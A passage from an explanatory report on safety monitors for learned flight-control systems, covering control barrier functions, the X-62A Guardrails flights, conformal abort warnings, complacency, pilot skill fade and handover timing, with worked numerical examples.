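where d*h*/d*t* is how fast the margin changes under that command, and α is a function that equals zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. In words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it has to shrink more and more slowly as the aircraft nears the limit, and at the limit it must not shrink at all.

To apply the condition, engineers need to know how a command affects the margin. They describe the aircraft's motion as d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* is how the state changes without a command and *g* is the effect of the command. The condition then becomes

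∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where ∇*h* shows how the margin depends on each part of the state. A computer can quickly find the command that satisfies this and is closest to the one the learned controller asked for.

For an altitude floor, the margin is the height above the floor, *h* = *H* − *H*min. Suppose for simplicity that the controller commands the vertical speed directly and α(*h*) is 0.1*h* per second. The condition then limits how fast the aircraft may descend.

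| Height above the floor | Fastest descent allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 100 ft/s |
| 500 ft | 50 ft/s |
| 100 ft | 10 ft/s |
| 0 ft | 0 ft/s |

If the learned controller commands a descent of 50 feet per second when the aircraft is 100 feet above the floor, the filter reduces this to 10. If it commands 5, the filter makes no change. An aircraft that always descends as fast as the filter allows will halve its height above the floor about every seven seconds and never reach the floor.

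A real aircraft can't change its vertical speed instantly. If it is sinking at 200 feet per second when it is 300 feet above the floor, it cannot follow the table, so engineers have to include the stopping distance in the margin. For an aircraft sinking at speed *v* that can pull up with acceleration *a*, they could define the margin as *h* = *H* − *H*min − *v*²/2*a*. With *a* = 32 ft/s², the margin in this example is 300 − 625 = −325 feet, and the negative value correctly indicates that the filter should have acted earlier.

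*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a filter of this kind on a detailed simulation of the X-62A. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the jet towards another aircraft, and the filter had to steer the jet clear.

### The Guardrails flights

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guardrails, a barrier-function system, completed all 14 of its test points over five flights on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. As far as its developers know, these were the first flights of such a system on a full-size aeroplane. A human pilot supplied the inputs, often trying to break the limits. No AI flew the aircraft, so the tests don't show how Guardrails would perform with a learned controller.

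Guardrails does not use the textbook condition directly, because the calculation becomes too slow for a complicated aircraft. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest margin along the simulated path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−β × margin).

Here β is a positive number that sets how close to the limit the system must be before it acts strongly. With a large margin, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. With no margin left, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If λ is 0.75 and the pilot commands 0.2 g while the backup commands 1 g, the aircraft receives a command of 0.8 g.

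In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between these limits and the pilot kept partial control throughout, but the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority. In another test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet towards a geofence, an invisible wall around the permitted airspace. Guardrails took almost full control and held the aircraft parallel to the wall.

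Guardrails enforced the g-load limits less exactly. It kept its commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the aircraft overshot by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. Singletary and colleagues still counted these tests as successes. The overshoots were small, and engineers could allow for them by setting the limit a little lower.

Some of the tests also caused rapid losses of speed. Guardrails had no limit to prevent this, and its model left out changes in airspeed. The safety pilot and the X-62A's own trips could still protect the aircraft, but an automatic system that protects altitude and lets speed drop could bring an aircraft closer to a stall. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow.

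Fourteen successes are encouraging but don't establish a low failure rate. A system that failed one such test in six would still have about an 8% chance of passing 14 in a row, if the tests were independent. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Test Pilot School used the X-62A in April 2026 to test improved safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Kohler doesn't say how well the rules worked.

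### A calibrated warning to abort

Guardrails acts by itself, whereas the monitor in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) alerts test pilots when they should abort a manoeuvre. A human flies the aircraft, and the uncertainty comes from the aircraft, because nobody yet knows exactly how it will respond.

The monitor was tested only in simulation, on a manoeuvre in which the pilot applies rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A run counted as unsafe once the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor was meant to warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before that happened.

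Feldman and colleagues simulated many versions of the aircraft, each responding slightly differently, until they had 50 unsafe runs as well as a number of safe ones. From the three latest readings, the monitor predicts the state of the aircraft a quarter of a second ahead. It then compares the prediction with the stored examples and calculates

score = (squared distance to the nearest unsafe example) − (squared distance to the nearest safe example).

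A low score means the aircraft looks more like the runs that were about to go wrong. The monitor's threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to limit how often a prediction misses. This method calibrates only the threshold.

Suppose the engineers will accept missing at most 10% of unsafe runs. They score each of the 50 unsafe examples against the others and rank the scores from lowest to highest. If the next unsafe run comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the ranking. (Technically, the 51 runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.) The engineers round 51 × 0.9 up to 46 and set the threshold at the 46th score. The next unsafe run then has at least a 46 in 51 chance, or about 90%, of scoring at or below the threshold and triggering a timely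 warning.

The guarantee covers missed warnings but not false alarms, so a monitor that sounded an alarm on every flight would meet it. Feldman and colleagues therefore measured false alarms separately and found that their monitor still raised few of them on safe runs. However, a simpler score based only on the predicted sideways acceleration did at least as well. Their more general method is probably useful mainly when no simple number can measure the danger.

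A quarter of a second also gives a pilot very little time to respond. Someone waiting for the alarm might just have time to begin reacting, but someone who first had to understand it would probably be too late. The method could give earlier warnings, though predictions further ahead would be less certain.

**Distribution shift** breaks the guarantee because the next run no longer comes from the same source as the examples. Suppose sideways acceleration built up gradually in every simulated aircraft but builds up suddenly in the real one. A quarter of a second before the real aircraft becomes unsafe, its run may still look safe. The monitor could then miss far more than 10% of unsafe runs, and the calculation would not show it. This is a concern in flight testing because pilots fly the tests to find out how the aircraft differs from its model.

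In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested how a related method copes with such a shift. They trained a controller to set the throttle of a simulated F-16, then added a filter that changed the throttle command if the predicted airspeed might break a rule. They calibrated the filter in normal conditions. In the hardest test, they changed the aerodynamics, capped the throttle, added noise and delay, and changed the target speed partway through. The aircraft had to be within 2% of the target speed for the last five seconds.

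The controller passed 12 of 20 runs alone, 15 with a simple filter that limited how quickly the throttle could change, and 19 with the conformal filter. The conformal filter was clearly better than no filter, but its advantage over the simple one could be due to chance. It also slowed the controller in normal conditions, increasing the time it took to settle at a new speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds.

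The 19 successes show only that the filter worked well in these conditions, although Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong guarantee under distribution shift. For a mathematical guarantee, engineers would have to know how large the shift could be and widen the filter's margins to match.

### Mistakes that break no limit

All of these monitors compare the aircraft with limits or examples that people chose in advance, so they can't catch a poor decision that stays within those limits or resembles those examples. The freight aircraft that lined up with a wet taxiway was otherwise flying normally, so no limit on its motion would have stopped it.

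The clearest measurement of this gap comes from simulated driving, because comparable evidence from aircraft is missing. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car commands that were wrong for its task but didn't immediately endanger it. These commands could make the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area, or take so long that it could no longer finish. They tested each monitor on 108 runs. Most of the commands came from a rule-based planner, and the researchers had inserted the mistakes into it.

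| Monitor | Wrong commands detected | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Switches to a backup if driving becomes unsafe | 0% | 44% |
| Also predicts whether the car can still complete its task | 59% | 73% |

The monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mistakes. The one that also checked the task did much better because Tsai and Hariri had given it the checkpoints, the restricted areas and the remaining fuel budget. Even so, the car failed to complete more than a quarter of its tasks.

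Engineers can often turn a known mistake into a new limit. To prevent the taxiway approach, they could store the surveyed position of every runway and use satellite navigation to check that the aircraft is lined up with the right one. This check would work even if the camera system were completely wrong. But someone has to think of the limit first, and some decisions are hard to express as limits. Whether to continue towards a storm or turn back, for example, depends on the fuel, the forecast, the passengers and the other airports nearby.

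### Can software detect unfamiliar conditions?

Engineers could try to detect the conditions that lead to mistakes, without having to list the mistakes. A detector of unfamiliar input compares the system's current input with its training data and gives a warning if the two are too different. One simple version measures the distance from the current image to the most similar training image, usually after reducing each image to a short list of numbers. Heavy rain might produce a large distance for a network trained only on clear mornings.

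The score from Feldman and colleagues' monitor depends only on the difference between two squared distances. A state with squared distances of 2 and 1 scores 1, and so does a state with squared distances of 101 and 100, although the second is unlike anything in the examples. A separate check on the distances themselves would reveal that the second state's score is unreliable.

But unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a mistake. A newly painted hangar beside the runway may look unlike anything in the training images without affecting the landing. A detector of unfamiliar input could easily warn about the hangar and still miss an ordinary-looking hazard, such as the side marking that misled TaxiNet.

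The detector is also harder to calibrate than the abort monitor. Engineers can use familiar images to limit its false alarm rate, but they can't guarantee in the same way that it will catch unfamiliar images, because they don't have a representative sample of everything the aircraft might meet.

Even the false-alarm target is hard to meet. If the camera takes ten images a second, the detector checks 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm on one image in 10,000 would interrupt the pilot between three and four times an hour. Meeting Alves and colleagues' target of about one false alarm in 10,000 hours would require a rate of about one in 360 million images. The detector could wait for several suspicious images in a row before giving a warning, which would remove many false alarms but leave the pilot less time to respond.

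### False alarms and early warnings

A monitor that warns a pilot has to act earlier than one that can fly the aircraft itself. In the earlier example, an aircraft sinking at 200 feet per second needed 625 feet to stop its descent. An automatic backup can take over just above that height. If a pilot needs five seconds to understand a warning and start to pull up, the aircraft descends another 1,000 feet first, so the warning has to come at 1,625 feet or higher.

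Many harmless manoeuvres will pass through those extra 1,000 feet. A pilot may be diving deliberately and planning to pull up at 1,200 feet, which would make an early warning a false alarm. This is a strong reason to let the monitor act automatically when the limit is clear and the backup manoeuvre is simple. A warning is better when the monitor can't determine the right action and a human has enough time to work it out.

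Letting a monitor act automatically adds a risk, because a false alarm moves the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues mention a pilot who thought a single unnecessary pull-up by an automatic ground-collision system would probably make pilots switch it off. They would then lose its protection in real emergencies. A failed sensor could also make a monitor fly a dangerous manoeuvre, so the monitor needs to check its input data and not act on readings that are missing or impossible.

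### Does a monitor make the overseer less watchful?

If a monitor prevents most accidents, the person overseeing the aircraft may pay less attention to the dangers the monitor doesn't cover. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, a 2024 Georgia Tech study by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. In the study, 28 non-pilots each worked in a flight simulator as an analyst, identifying ships along a coast while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. Enemy ships could damage the aircraft if it came within range.

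One version of the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, so the analyst had to redirect it around enemy ships. The other avoided them by itself, using a route-finding algorithm and control barrier functions. Every participant flew with each version, both with few ships to identify and with many.

| With many ships | Analyst must intervene | Aircraft avoids ships itself |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Higher | Low, except when avoidance failed |
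| Spread of overall scores (middle half of participants) | 0.163 | 0.057 |
| People who passed the situation-awareness question | 70.3% | 44.4% |

With few ships, damage was negligible and situation awareness was about the same for both versions. With many ships, automatic avoidance reduced damage and made the results more consistent, but missions took longer and fewer people could correctly answer a question about what was happening around the aircraft.

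This drop may not mean that people were less watchful. The paper's examples show that the question changed with the version. After one flight people had to say how many enemy ships had appeared, and after the other, which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may have been harder. Eye tracking also showed no significant change in where people looked. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the automatic avoidance, or may have had too much to do.

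The failures of the avoidance software are more worrying. Sometimes the danger zones around several ships left no safe path, so the software could find no command that satisfied all its limits. It gave no warning and kept the aircraft flying towards the ships. If the analyst didn't notice and change the route, the aircraft took damage. At least five of the damage scores came from such failures. People said afterwards that they trusted the system less, which was reasonable but too late to prevent the damage.

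A monitor can increase the number of mistakes that get through if it makes the pilot less alert. Suppose a learned system makes 100 mistakes, of which 60 break a written limit and 40 don't. A pilot working without a monitor catches 80% of both kinds and misses 20. If a monitor catches all 60 that break a limit and the pilot stays just as alert, only 8 get through. But if the pilot relaxes and catches only 40% of the rest, 24 get through, more than without the monitor. In this example, the monitor reduces the total only if the pilot still catches more than half of the mistakes it can't detect.

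The severity of mistakes matters as well as their number, because hitting the ground is far worse than taking an inefficient route. A monitor that prevents the most serious accidents could be worth having even if a relaxed pilot misses more of the minor mistakes. The taxiway approach, however, is serious and hard to express as a limit on the aircraft's motion.

Designers can reduce the risk by making sure a monitor always alerts the pilot when it fails. In the Georgia Tech simulator, the software could have sounded an alarm as soon as it failed to find a safe command. Pilots also need to know which limits the monitor checks, so they can concentrate on the rest. A freight pilot who knows the monitor checks speed and height but not the choice of runway has a good reason to look up and check the colour of the lights.

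## What happens to flying skill when the human rarely takes over?

Pilots who rarely fly by hand can still steer an aircraft reasonably well, but they get worse at the thinking that hand-flying requires, such as keeping track of position and recognising a failed instrument. Someone overseeing a learned flight system needs those thinking skills most, because they have to work out that the system is wrong before they start steering. This section relies on skill-loss experiments that all used conventional automation and ordinary emergencies, because comparable evidence on learned systems is missing.

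### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who automate a job usually keep a person for the parts they can't automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this can make the person's work harder even though there is less of it. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

An operator who takes over a plant needs manual skill to steady it and thinking skill to diagnose the fault, and both fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Without practice, operators lose, in particular, their fine judgement of how far and when to move a control, so a former expert may perform like a beginner after years of monitoring.

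Being out of practice also makes faults harder to diagnose. Suppose the freight pilot adds power to climb away from the taxiway and the nose swings further than expected. A pilot in good practice would suspect the aircraft, but a rusty one can't tell whether the aircraft has a fault or they used the rudder clumsily.

Rarely taking over can also weaken thinking skills. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that operators develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. They also need to know the current state of the process, and operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to learn it. The freight pilot disconnected the system at 450 feet, with only about 45 seconds left before touchdown.

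When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so the task is harder than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The rarity of takeovers doesn't by itself justify training people for them. If a human needs to take over only once in several decades, the training could cost more than the accidents it prevents, and the operator might do better to spend the money on another automatic monitor. The case for training is much stronger when a failed takeover would kill people and no automatic backup can step in. It also depends on how fast skills fade, which varies widely between skills.

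### Which skills fade

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped their flying completely and tested them four months later. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had originally learned to do so thoroughly. But they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations. US rules reflect this difference. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years can still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

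Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. To find out which skills they keep, Casner and colleagues tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. These were apparently the same pilots who missed a quarter of their altitude calls in Casner and Schooler's study. They flew into Memphis, an airport unfamiliar to most of them, with a copilot who followed orders but offered no advice.

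The pilots flew an arrival with the autopilot on. They also flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (breaking off the landing and climbing away) by hand, both with a flight director showing them how to steer and an autothrottle controlling the engines, and with neither. Straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude counted as a miss.

| Assignments missed | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director and autothrottle | By hand, with neither |
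|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on arrival | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude on arrival | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Speed on missed approach | Not tested | 12 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

The differences on arrival could be due to chance. Pilots who practised more did not do significantly better, although only two of the sixteen ever practised with all the automation switched off. On the approaches, the few pilots who strayed from the landing path noticed quickly and climbed away. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were mostly intact, with some decay that might merit extra practice.

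The missed approach, the manoeuvre the freight pilot needed, is the exception. The pilots controlled speed much better when they worked the throttles themselves than when the autothrottle did it. Casner and colleagues had also noticed that pilots missed many speeds and altitudes in the hand-flown arrivals, and suspected either the autothrottle or the pilots' understanding of it when the autopilot was off. A learned flight system that returns steering to the pilot but still controls the engines could therefore be harder to take over from than one that returns full control.

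The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. They had to navigate from one radio beacon to the next instead of letting the flight computer follow the route. All sixteen had learned to do this in basic training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, but the group missed 5 of 32 altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they missed altitudes in the hand-flown arrivals, the average error was under 1,000 feet. An error of more than 4,000 feet looks more like a descent that the pilot forgot or planned wrongly than like clumsy flying.

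Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then gave the pilots a wrong heading, a wrong altitude and finally a blocked airspeed system that made every airspeed display wrong in the same way. Pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble with recognising failures, among other tasks, than with hand-flying. The blocked airspeed system is the closest of the three to a cognitive mistake, because pilots can't detect it by comparing the displays and have to know what speed a given pitch and power setting should produce.

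Pilots whose minds had wandered more while the automation was running also tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Supervising the automation attentively may help pilots keep their thinking skills by giving them some practice on every flight. But this is only a correlation, and pilots with weaker navigation skills might also find the automation's work less interesting to follow.

### Does recent practice matter?

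In a larger study, Haslbeck and Hörmann did find a link between recent hand-flying and performance. They had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the landing path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school. ICAO (2024), the United Nations aviation agency, quotes their finding that first officers on the long-haul A340 generally had more difficulty than those on the short-haul A320.

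Both studies can be right. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, and sixteen pilots are too few to reveal a modest effect of practice. Haslbeck and Hörmann measured small deviations, where Bainbridge expected skill to fade first. Their comparison also has a weakness, because long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in more than practice. For example, the long-haul pilots flew the A340, a heavier aircraft.

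Future overseers may also retain less skill than both studies suggest. Casner's pilots were veterans who had all learned to fly on instruments by hand. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. A pilot who trains mainly to supervise a learned system might never learn to fly by hand well enough to retain the skill.

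### Emergencies that pilots expect

Airlines train their pilots for rare emergencies, but the pilots often know what is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a 2013 study in which Stephen Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well this training carries over to a real surprise. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training (a stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off), each in its familiar training form and in a less predictable one. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

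An announced emergency exercise leaves out most of the task. In a real emergency, the pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out, perhaps while startled. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises only the last of these steps. Repeating the exercise in the same form can also teach the pilot the wrong cue. If the engine always fails at the same speed on the same runway, the pilot can learn to respond to the speed rather than to the swing of the nose.

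Researchers in the Netherlands later tested whether less predictable training works better. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 runs in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft to practise engine and rudder failures. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side affected. Before each new pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would fail.

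The main test was a surprise and combined the failures. The right engine began to lose power during the take-off run, the rudder later became weak, and the pilots had to find a way to land that they had never practised. The pilots who had the unpredictable training had taken longer to identify failures during practice, but they understood this situation better and performed better. In a separate test with a false airspeed reading, which neither group had practised, the groups did not differ significantly.

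The unpredictable training seems to have helped pilots apply what they had learned to a new combination of problems, without preparing them for surprises in general. But with ten pilots in each group, a small general benefit could easily have gone undetected. If the same is true of learned flight systems, practice with one misidentified runway might help a pilot notice another, but might not help them notice that the system is flying an approach badly because its developers rewarded the wrong thing.

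In a talk reported in *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012), Ohio State University professor David Woods said researchers had recommended in the mid-1990s that pilots practise non-routine situations and cascades of events. He thought the industry still hadn't taken this advice seriously.

### Practising on a learned system's mistakes

Pilots can learn how a conventional autopilot behaves because it has a limited number of modes. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes the effort airlines put into teaching pilots the order of these modes and what triggers each change. A pilot who knows the order can notice when a change fails to happen. Barshi, a NASA researcher, thinks Korean Air Lines flight 007 was probably lost in 1983 partly because the crew didn't notice that the autopilot had stayed in heading mode when it should have switched to navigation mode.

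Pilots using a network like TaxiNet have to learn where it tends to go wrong rather than memorise a list of modes. They might need to know, for example, that it drifts when the aircraft's shadow crosses the camera image on a clear afternoon. Few pilots will learn this from experience. If a system makes one serious mistake in 10,000 approaches, a pilot who flies 300 approaches a year will encounter one about every 33 years.

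A company with 100 such pilots would have about three mistakes a year, and it could replay them in a simulator for all of them. But it can replay only the mistakes that someone noticed. If a system briefly mistook a taxiway for the runway and then corrected itself, the pilot may not have noticed anything odd.

Developers could add examples from their own tests to pilot training. Pilots ought to see cases like the side-marking failure that Chakraborty and Bansal found in TaxiNet. Someone who had watched the aircraft follow the wrong line on a bright morning would be less likely to relax in good weather. However, some failures found in a simulator may never occur in a real aircraft, and training time is limited.

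Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert was a mistake, because they would stop trusting the computer. That objection applies less in a simulator. To keep pilots from learning to take over too often, trainers could include manoeuvres that look odd but are correct, such as an early turn to avoid traffic, and mark pilots down for needless takeovers as well as missed ones. They could also tell pilots how often the system really fails.

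A simulator can't reproduce a mistake that nobody has discovered, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses to known faults. Checking the colour of the lights is a good strategy for the freight pilot because it works whether the system has been misled by wet pavement, a shadow or something no one has thought of.

An update to the system can make this training outdated. Suppose pilots have practised on 30 known mistakes, and the developers then retrain the system, which removes 20 of them and introduces 10 new ones. Two-thirds of the practice now makes pilots suspicious in situations where the system is right, and they have no practice with the new mistakes. Something like this is plausible, since one attempt to fix TaxiNet's trouble at a runway intersection made TaxiNet worse overall.

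Developers can run the 30 old cases through the new version and drop those it handles well. Finding the 10 new mistakes is harder and requires a fresh search. An operator could refuse to fly an update until its pilots had trained on it, but this would delay fixes for dangerous mistakes. A compromise would be to release those fixes at once, with a short briefing on what had changed, and hold back other updates until the next simulator session.

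### What the FAA asks pilots to do

The latest US safety alert on hand-flying is the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). The FAA's *All Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* lists no later one on the subject through 2025. Of the agency's first two alerts in 2026, one concerned space launches, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2026), and the other, *SAFO 26002* (2026), concerned cockpit voice recorders.

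The 2017 alert recommends that airlines allow and encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit. Occasionally this should include the whole departure and arrival, and perhaps the whole flight. The captain decides when it is appropriate, considering factors such as weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never hand-flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, and none of the experiments described above produced such a number.

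The FAA wants pilots to practise with each approved combination of automation, including hand-flying with the autothrottle on, which caused much trouble in Casner's simulator. It also suggests practising recovery from an out-of-trim aircraft and go-arounds from unusual heights, both of which a freight pilot might need after disconnecting a learned system at 450 feet. In its alert, the FAA says that hand-flying takes thinking as well as motor skill, and that pilots must know, among other things, how to manage the aircraft's energy and anticipate its behaviour.

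It is hard to tell whether these recommendations have worked. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* reported that a 2013 alert had cited "an increase in manual handling errors" in flight data. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, according to AviTrader (2016). The FAA has since drawn up a survey, *SAFO Survey for Training*, that asks airlines what they did in response to the 2017 alert. According to The Spectator, pilots at leading American and European airlines fly by hand for only a few minutes per flight.

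The FAA's newer and broader guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers hand-flying alongside the management of automation, monitoring and energy. This mix of skills is closer to an overseer's job, where steering is only part of the work.

Private pilots have received similar advice. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports on a November briefing by a US safety committee about accidents in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. General aviation has about 40 such accidents a year, roughly half of them fatal, and the committee names automation as one of several contributing factors. An autopilot can hold height and heading while ice builds up or the fuel becomes unbalanced, so the pilot feels nothing until the problem is serious. Bainbridge had described the same effect in industrial plants. The committee recommends regular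 hand-flying and knowing how to disconnect the automation quickly.

### Is regular hand-flying worth the risk?

Hand-flying maintains skill and also keeps the pilot's attention on the flight. In Casner's experiment, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when hand-flying with the flight director, and 6.9% when hand-flying without it. Pilots can also practice their thinking skills while the automation is on. For example, to descend 9,000 feet at 300 feet per nautical mile, an aircraft has to start down 30 nautical miles out. A pilot who works this out before looking at the computer's answer practices planning and also checks the computer.

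The drawback of hand flying is that the pilot may fly worse than the system. Suppose a learned system makes 10 serious mistakes in 100,000 approaches, and an unpractised pilot catches half of them, so five go uncaught. Now suppose the company has pilots fly one approach in ten by hand, and the practice raises their catch rate to 70%. The system then flies 90,000 approaches and makes nine mistakes, of which 2.7 go uncaught. Hand flying improves safety overall if pilots make fewer than 2.3 serious errors in the 10,000 approaches they fly, or about one in 4,300.

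A competent pilot in good weather should manage that easily. But if the system were 100 times as reliable and the catch rates stayed the same, the limit would be one serious error in about 430,000 hand-flown approaches. As learned systems improve, practice on real flights becomes harder to justify, and more practice will have to move to simulators. Neither catch rate in this example comes from an experiment, and the gain from practice could be much smaller than 20 percentage points.

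### Handing tasks back to the pilot

Automation could also occasionally return a task to the pilot. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that would be absurd.

A 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy suggests that briefly giving an automated task back to people can be enough to improve their monitoring. People flew a computer simulation while an automated routine watched the engine gauges. During the first 40 minutes, they caught few of the routine's failures. The experimenters then had some of them watch the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the routine took the job back, these people caught significantly more of its failures. But the experiment measured monitoring over a few half-hour sessions, so it doesn't show whether periodically giving tasks back would preserve flying skill over months or years.

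A learned flight system could hand back the controls in calm air, at a safe height and with plenty of notice. This would keep the pilot's manual skills in practice, although the flying would be much easier than taking over in an emergency. Thinking skills may need a different exercise. For example, the system could prompt the pilot to point to the runway before outlining it on the camera picture. The pilot would then have to find the runway independently on every approach, a step that would have exposed the taxiway mistake.

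Exercises like this add work at a busy time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. It would be safer to ask for the runway ten miles out than at 600 feet, if the pilot can see it from there.

Some overseers cannot take over manual control. The F-22 pilot who directed an uncrewed FQ-44 gave it high-level directives, and someone at a ground console may have no flight controls. These overseers have to stay good at judging what the aircraft should do next. They could practise by choosing a route or manoeuvre before they see the system's choice and, if the two differ, finding out why.

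## How long does it take to regain control, and what goes wrong in the handover?

People can usually reach the controls within a few seconds, but they may need much longer to understand the problem and stabilize the aircraft. Handovers tend to go wrong when the pilot steers before working out what is happening, or doesn't know which controls the automation is still operating. Comparable evidence on learned flight systems is missing, so the measurements below come from conventional autopilots, simulators and cars.

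### Five stages and one time budget

In a handover, the pilot notices a sign of trouble, diagnoses the problem, decides what to do, acts on the controls and stabilises the aircraft. The handover succeeds only if

noticing + diagnosing + deciding + acting + stabilising ≤ time budget,

where every term is a time. The time budget starts at the first sign of a mistake, whether or not the pilot sees it. Because the sum includes the recovery manoeuvre, the budget in this calculation runs until the aircraft would hit the ground.

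Suppose the system disconnects with a loud alarm when an aircraft is 2,000 feet above the ground and descending at 3,000 feet a minute. At that rate, or 50 feet a second, the aircraft would hit the ground in 40 seconds. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a startling event usually disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. Levelling the wings and adding power might take another six. If the pilot then pulls up with an extra 0.2 g, or 6.4 feet per second squared, the aircraft needs 50² ÷ (2 × 6.4) ≈ 195 feet to stop descending, a distance it would have covered in about four seconds at its original rate. That leaves 40 − 20 − 6 − 4 = 10 seconds to diagnose the problem and decide what to do, with no margin above the ground.

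A mistake that sets off no alarm can use up the same time in another way.

| | Alarm at 2,000 feet | No alarm; pilot calmly notices at 1,000 feet | No alarm; pilot is startled at 1,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Startle | 20 s | 0 s | 20 s |
| Acting and stabilising | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for diagnosing and deciding | 10 s | 10 s | None; 10 s too late |

The 20 seconds is only a rough allowance. A startled pilot can still act in that time, and the action may help or do harm. The stages can also overlap. A pilot who levels off before knowing exactly what is wrong gains time to diagnose it, and climbing away from an approach is a good response to many mistakes.

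### Who starts the handover?

A system can alert the pilot to take over if it detects that it is nearing a limit, such as rain heavier than any in its training images. The alert cuts the time the pilot takes to notice the problem to almost nothing. If it comes early enough, the pilot can check the instruments and take hold of the controls before the system disengages.

A monitor can also force a handover, as a safety trip does on the X-62A. The alarm gets the pilot's attention at once, but the pilot has had no time to prepare and the aircraft is already close to a limit.

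Pilots get the least warning when they start the handover themselves, because nothing marks the moment when the system goes wrong. The system keeps flying towards the wrong place until the pilot notices and while the pilot decides whether to take over, a decision the pilot doesn't face when the system requests a handover or disconnects. The freight pilot took only 15 seconds to disconnect the system after noticing the blue lights, but by then 55 of the roughly 100 seconds between 1,000 feet and touchdown had gone.

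A pilot who starts the handover already knows part of what is wrong and chooses when to disconnect, so the disconnection itself shouldn't come as a shock. A cognitive mistake by the system is likely to require this kind of handover, because a system that has mistaken a taxiway for a runway hasn't detected a problem that would trigger a request for help.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, lost over the Atlantic in 2009, shows how a handover can fail even when the crew is warned immediately. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the accident from the flight recorders in its 2012 final report.

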